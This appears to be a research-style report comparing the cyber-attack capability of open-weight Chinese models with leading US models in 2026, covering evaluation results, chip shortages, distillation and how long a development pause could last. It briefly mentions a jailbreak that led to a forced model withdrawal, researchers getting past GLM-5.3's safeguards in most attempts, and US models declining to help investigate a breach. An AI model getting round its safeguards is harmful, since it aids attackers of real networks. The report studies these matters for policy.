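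Other official estimates from that summer were similar. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, a lag of four months, compared with six months overall.

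AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of tasks the best models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that pace, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's (2^(4/4.7)), and a leader seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend.

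The followers' models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with the follower's model, which partly makes up for its lower success rate.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen.

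### Kimi K3 against the leaders

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the model. They tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also includes results for two earlier Claude models, taken from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

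| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps short of the leading models but only three to five months behind them. It narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 161 days earlier, but scored below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before K3's release. The gap in steps was large because the leaders had gone from 16 steps to 28.5 between February and July.

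The single full completion is weak evidence of how reliable Kimi K3 is. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will complete at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time, so Kimi K3 might be as reliable as the first version of Mythos Preview. It is very unlikely to match the best closed models, because a model with a 60% success rate would do this badly only about 0.2% of the time.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in one piece of browser software. It gives partial credit for progress towards an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial credit, because it did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws. The leaders achieved it on 20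 on average. A defender worried about complete attacks would care more about these counts than about the overall scores.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure full capability, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. The difference in what an ordinary user could get from the models was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

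The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was considerably more reliable on long tasks than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges. But Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set.

### Did followers match the April jump?

Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead.

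By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 at 157, GPT-5.5 at 162, Mythos Preview at 165, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. Barry puts the resulting lag at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

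That lag is measured to October, when Epoch AI published the comparison, rather than to GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model with a higher score, on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days (4.2 months) later, and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after that. Z.ai was therefore between four and five months behind at release, which is consistent with AISI's range and close to Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

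Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. But Epoch AI had suspected since June that the best models were already near the highest possible score on that test, which would make it a poor measure of any lead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading models.

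On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results for Moonshot's next model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither finished the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Moonshot's removal of hacking data had not kept the model below the June frontier.

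Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a lag of 4.9 months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

These results partly answer the question AISI left open in July. Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months above the old trend, so if followers had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched it after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Moonshot matched Mythos 5, which is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so it had probably passed Mythos Preview too. It published the weights only 6.9 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Followers therefore seem to have made a jump of their own. The jump may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because at the low end of Epoch AI's interval Mythos Preview was three months above trend, and the expected wait would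 have been seven to ten months.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic (2026) described "a striking leap" from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders from 7 April, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The restricted release makes it possible to measure how long others took to reach a capability that Anthropic had withheld.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the restricted release |
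|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which completes The Last Ones in three of ten runs | 23 April | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 63 |
| Moonshot announces Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones | 16 July | 100 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index | 14 August | 129 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI finds comparable to Mythos 5 | 4 November | 211 |

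GPT-5.5's result equals the first one AISI published for Mythos Preview, but AISI had tested an early version. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version, which in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI had therefore matched Anthropic's early version within weeks, but not the one defenders were using.

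Anthropic's researchers count the time differently. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the restricted release had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that such models "have now arrived". By this count, the head start lasted more than four months, from April until GLM-5.3 came out. Abdullahi (2026) summarised the company's results in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

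Withholding Mythos Preview delayed only people who could have misused a closed model despite its safeguards. They had to wait 16 days for GPT-5.5, or perhaps 63 days for Fable 5 if they needed a model as capable as the stronger version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have sold access in April while keeping the weights private, as it does with its other models. Attackers who need weights to run without safeguards would have waited just as long for an open-weight model from Moonshot or Z.ai.

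### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI calculated that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

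It is harder to say how much of this depended on the withheld model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and spending a similar amount on older models might also have uncovered many flaws. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

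Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws but perhaps not at finding them. Its skill at exploitation still helped defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Defenders could spend less time on false alarms and better prioritize fixes.

Defenders found flaws faster than they fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers may have fixed some of those without the ledger being updated. If the count is roughly right, followers reached comparable capability before defenders had repaired most of the flaws they had found.

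A fix also protects users only once they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had them. A few months' lead therefore helps defenders less when their updates take weeks to reach users.

Defenders also benefit from the followers' models. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Axios reported that the hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help. So defenders lose their exclusive access when an open-weight follower arrives, but not necessarily their whole advantage.

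### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had tried withholding a model seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and released only a small version. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce misleading news or spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

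On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy of OpenAI's withheld model at the same size. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in computing. They had caught up after 189 days, so for the last 75 days that OpenAI withheld its model, people could already download a similar one.

In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 so far. That could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was never very dangerous. The 189 days it took to copy GPT-2 are close to the 211 days Moonshot needed to publish a model beyond Mythos Preview, but this is probably a coincidence. Two researchers could copy GPT-2 on a modest budget, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 1,800 times as many parameters.

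### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was. On 26 June, the department let it restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American organisations. Both models were back on 1 July, after 19 days.

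Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during those 19 days. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model matched Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks while Washington was still debating how to release Anthropic's models. SecureWorld said in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and argued that this changed the case for restricting Mythos. AISI's results don't support the idea that the two models are equal in overall cyber capability, since GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated network. A match in finding bugs is more plausible, because earlier models were already good at that.

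The episode shows that a government can quickly halt the deployment of a closed model, which no government could have done with GLM-5.2.

The order provides little evidence about a halt to development. It withdrew two finished models from customers, but Anthropic still had its staff, computers and the models themselves. The company released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Even a complete stop of 19 days would have been hard to detect, because the leading labs usually go longer than that between releases. The order also applied to only one company, so its competitors could carry on.

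### Competitors who were not holding back

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are only two cases, and in both, one company restricted a release while it and everyone else kept developing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must have done most of the work beforehand. The gap therefore reflects how close the two companies already were, rather than how quickly a competitor can respond to a pause.

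If OpenAI and Google had also stopped in early April, GPT-5.5 would not have come out, and the followers' 100 to 211 days would be the better guide. But those times were measured while the leaders kept releasing new models, which Chinese developers could study and use, and had to compete with for customers. If the leaders had paused, followers might have had less to learn from and less reason to hurry, and so taken longer. But they might also have attracted customers and staff from the paused companies and moved faster.

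The followers showed little restraint in 2026. The clearest example of restraint was Z.ai's delay of about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, about a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the strengthened safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

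## Chips, distillation and shared methods as causes of the lag

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading American labs but trail them by only months. If they stay this close mainly through their own research, they would keep advancing during a pause. If they depend on copying the leaders' models and methods, they would slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

### China's shortage of chips

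Analysts compare computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest data centres in China. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times its capacity.

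Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Horinger and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate that the site's AI buildings could support 286 megawatts of computers. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times as much as an H100. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two looked likely to match Horinger.

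China's total capacity is much larger than that of one site. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. But that is only about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China and make it harder for Huawei to produce its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's computing output in 2028 at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in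 ten times its domestic supply, it would have eleven times as much memory, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips smuggled into China and Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Renting was legal, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules set no limit on how much a Chinese customer could rent, even of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

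That forecast dates from October, before the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November. Parekh writes that the government and the American labs acted together that month against smuggling, foreign rental and distillation, and that the American lead is growing from between three and six months to nine months. No measurement yet confirms that the lead is growing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new limits, so the effect can only appear in later models.

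The United States could also loosen its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Why the shortage costs only months

A company's total computing capacity determines how many customers it can serve and how many experiments it can run. It has less effect on the size of a single training run, because one run uses only part of the total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing. That prediction was too optimistic about China's models, but the distinction between model performance and total computing is useful.

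Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, very close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Leading models need more compute than this, but less than many outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. The table shows how long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take on those assumptions if a developer had a whole site to itself.

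| Site | H100-equivalents | Share of peak speed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 40% | 36 |
| Horinger, low estimate | 36,000 | 40% | 80 |
| Horinger, with poor software | 81,000 | 20% | 71 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | 40% | Under 3 |

Even in the slower cases, Horinger could finish the run in less than three months. The owner of Colossus 2 would finish one run about a month sooner than the central estimate for Horinger, and could use that month for a dozen more runs to find out which methods work. A shortage of chips therefore hurts a follower's research more than its ability to repeat a known recipe.

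It is less clear how well Chinese chips work in training. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the chips' software has many bugs and poor documentation, so Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at 40% of peak speed, they would need about 76 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

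Kaplan's figure may not cover the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov points out, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the statement covers "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more compute. Other developers may also need more compute for the same result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

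backslashN worries that the low figure weakens any international agreement that relies on monitoring large groups of chips. Trailing developers might soon have enough unmonitored computing to use the leaders' methods, if they don't already.

### How better methods reduce the need for chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast this happens with the formula

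C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of training operations and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k is the gain in capability from each increase in computing. The analysts estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family with the same methods and different amounts of computing. The average was 0.168.

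Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That rise offsets a fall in ln F of 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, so the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, every year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations in January, and a follower has the compute for only 10²⁵. A year later, better methods have cut the operations needed for the same capability to 10²⁵, so the follower can match the January model. It trails by a year even though it has the same methods as the leader. If its methods were six months out of date, it would trail by 18 months.

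This example keeps the follower's computing fixed, but in reality both sides add chips. The frontier rose by 0.55 capability units a year, and better methods explain 0.297 of that. The rest corresponds to the leaders' training computing growing about 4.5-fold a year. If the follower's computing grows at the same rate, it stays at one sixth of the leader's, and the follower stays 0.30 units behind (0.168 × ln 6), a distance the frontier covers in about six and a half months.

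| Follower's share of the leader's computing | Lag if the follower's computing is fixed | Lag if both grow 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 months | 4 months |
| One sixth | 12 months | 6.6 months |
| One ninth | 15 months | 8 months |
| One fourteenth | 18 months | 10 months |

These lags all assume that the follower has the leader's current methods. The last column comes close to the range that outsiders have measured. A follower with between a third and a ninth of the leader's computing power should lag by four to eight months. One with a fourteenth, the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, should lag by ten months.

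Most measured lags are shorter than that. One likely reason is that the leaders' training runs are less than fourteen times larger than the followers', since followers also rent foreign chips and leaders use much of their capacity for other things. Followers may also be getting help from the leaders' models, or their test scores may overstate what they can do.

DeepSeek V3 provides a rough check. It scored at least as high on the ECI as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 189 days earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about an eighth as much computing. At a sixfold improvement per year, 189 days of progress would have cut the requirement to about 40% of what Anthropic used. DeepSeek used less than a third of that reduced amount.

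DeepSeek may have had better methods than Anthropic. Its model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which saves a lot of computing. But Epoch AI called its estimate of the computing used for Claude speculative, and McCandlish now says outsiders generally overestimate the computing behind Anthropic's models. If Anthropic used a third of what Epoch AI estimated, DeepSeek's efficiency was close to what the sixfold trend predicts.

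The predicted lag is less uncertain than the sixfold figure. A follower with a sixth of the computing would be 4.7 months behind under the lowest of the three values of k, from Llama 3.1, and 7.8 months behind under the highest, from Llama 2. A lower k makes the estimated improvement in methods much faster, but it also means a shortage of computing reduces capability less.

The formula also assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale, which is often false. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A follower that trains smaller models would then gain less from copying the leader, and its lag would be longer than in the table. The effect is probably modest for Moonshot or DeepSeek, because the difference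 in size between their runs and the leaders' is much smaller than the 100,000-fold difference in Davidson's example.

### Progress after the first stage of training

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes only a little over half of the frontier's improvement to it (0.297 out of 0.55). Both can be right, since the paper's estimate covers models up to 2025 and Kaplan could see Anthropic's training data for 2026.

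Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so small differences in these scores mean little.

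A follower with a good pretrained model can add later advances through reinforcement learning without pretraining a new one, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. But labs have since increased the amount of reinforcement learning they do, so R1's low cost is a poor guide to the cost of catching up in 2026.

It is harder to find new methods than to apply them, and a lack of chips slows the search. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

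progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

A follower with as much research labour as the leader but a sixth of the computing power would progress at 6^(−0.45), or 45%, of the leader's pace. With a fourteenth of the computing power, it would progress at 30%. Chinese developers have kept up much better than that, which suggests they get many of their methods from others.

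Labour in this formula includes work done by AI, so the leaders may gain a further advantage from their own models. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its research computing. On either estimate, a follower with fewer chips and weaker internal models would struggle to match the acceleration.

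### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest, one token at a time. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −Σ ln p(next token)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave a token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 80%, it adds only 0.2.

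Distillation saves computation because the student model doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight of its attempts, and under DeepSeek's training method for R1 it would learn nothing from them. One correct solution from a teacher model gives it something to learn from immediately.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 measures the benefit of distillation using Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%.

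The gain is large, but the conditions were unusually good for distillation. The student was much smaller than the teacher, and DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning, whereas an outsider querying OpenAI's models would mostly learn from final answers. The DeepSeek researchers thought that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

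In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

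If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain about 32 billion. That is 0.2% of the data DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so distillation can't have replaced pretraining. It could still have mattered a lot in the later stages of training, since 800,000 examples were enough to transform the Qwen model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to explain much of its progress, unless it also collected data in ways Anthropic did not detect.

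In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers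 from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

These cases show that Chinese companies and universities routinely use the outputs of American models. They are weaker evidence about competition at the frontier, because GPT-4o was already 21 months old when the Meituan paper appeared, and most of the student models were small and built to be cheap.

American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against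 intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

Each side's answer serves its own interests. If distillation is the main cause, the United States has a stronger case for restricting access to its models, and Chinese developers deserve less credit. The best test would be to train the same large model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without. Neither side is known to have published such a comparison.

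Release dates offer some indirect evidence about distillation. Z.ai could not freely query Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar capability, was available for only about 47 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, not counting its forced withdrawal in June. That is enough time to improve a model in its last stage of training, but probably not to build most of its ability. Z.ai could also have learned from GPT-5.5, which was available from April, and it had its model practise cyber tasks directly.

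Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag, especially in skills that a developer targets, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason the lag is short. If followers lost access to American models, they would have to replace those models' answers with more reinforcement learning, which needs chips. Losing access during a chip shortage would therefore set them back more than either problem would alone.

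### Published research, staff and theft

DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, so any other developer could use it. American labs share much less. When METR examined Anthropic's research for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

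A lab can keep its methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, but releasing the model still shows other labs that its capabilities are possible.

People carry methods with them when they change jobs. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Some knowledge is also stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag for that model at once, because the thief would need neither the leader's methods nor its training chips.

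Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### What followers would lose if the leaders stopped

If the leading labs stopped training stronger models but kept selling their existing ones, followers would immediately lose some of these sources of progress and keep others.

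| Source of followers' progress | After the leaders stop |
|---|---|
| Outputs of models already on sale | Useful until followers match those models |
| Demonstrations of new abilities | End |
| Leaders' unpublished methods | Spread for a while, then run out |
| Research by followers and universities | Continues |
| Staff leaving the leading labs | Continues, and may increase |
| New chips | Continue, and may become easier to get |

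The measured lag is a reasonable guide to how long followers would need to reach the level where the leaders stopped, because most of what they need to get there would still be available during a pause. They could still distill the leaders' models, which would also remain proof of what is possible. Researchers at the leading labs would have less to do and might leave for other companies. If the leaders also bought fewer chips, prices might fall and developers outside the pause could buy or rent more, unless export controls stopped them.

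Once followers caught up with leaders that had paused, they would have to find new methods themselves, with less research computing than the leaders have now. The researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A follower that depended on them would slow down after catching up, and any calculation of a pause's length has to allow for this. Greenblatt's formula suggests that the follower's progress in methods could fall to less than half the leaders' former pace. The fall would be smaller if several Chinese developers kept sharing their research and weights with one another.

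Some open-weight developers have already become less open. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, although it scored higher on the ECI than any open-weight model before Kimi K3. If more developers withheld their weights, weaker followers would lose a free starting point. Anyone who then timed a pause by open-weight releases alone would overestimate how far behind the nearest outsider was.

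## How a lag converts into a length of pause

The length of pause that a lag allows depends on the size of the lag, how far the leaders slow down, how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders, and what both sides do with their chips in the meantime. A four-month lag may therefore not allow a four-month pause. The simple accounting below was made for this report. Published models of AI races leave out some of its assumptions and add others.

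### Stopping, slowing and postponement

Measure capability in months of the leaders' normal progress, so that leaders under no restraint advance by one month every month. A first answer needs three quantities:

- L is the followers' lag, in months, when restraint begins.
- s is the leaders' pace under restraint, as a fraction of normal. A full stop is s = 0 and half speed is s = 0.5.
- k is the share of the followers' progress that comes from the leaders, for example through distillation or staff who change jobs.

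A follower with a steady lag also advances by one month every month. Its own work supplies 1 − k of that, and the leaders supply k. If the leaders slow down to s, and their contribution shrinks in proportion, the followers' pace becomes

(1 − k) + ks

The leaders still advance at s, so the distance between them shrinks each month by (1 − k) + ks − s, which equals (1 − k)(1 − s). Dividing the starting distance by this speed gives the time the followers need:

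time to catch up = L / ((1 − k)(1 − s))

During that time, the frontier falls behind its normal schedule by 1 − s months every month. Multiplying the two gives the postponement, which is how much later the frontier reaches a given level because of the restraint:

postponement = L / (1 − k)

The leaders' pace has cancelled out.

| Lag (L) | Share from leaders (k) | Leaders' pace (s) | Time to catch up | Postponement |
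|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | Full stop | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0 | Half speed | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 0 | Full stop | 8 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | Full stop | 16 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | Half speed | 32 months | 16 months |

A lab can run at half speed for twice as long as it can stop completely, but each month at half speed delays progress by only half a month. The better choice depends on what the time is for. A full stop lets researchers spend the whole period studying one generation of models. A slowdown gives governments more time to write rules, but the models keep improving meanwhile.

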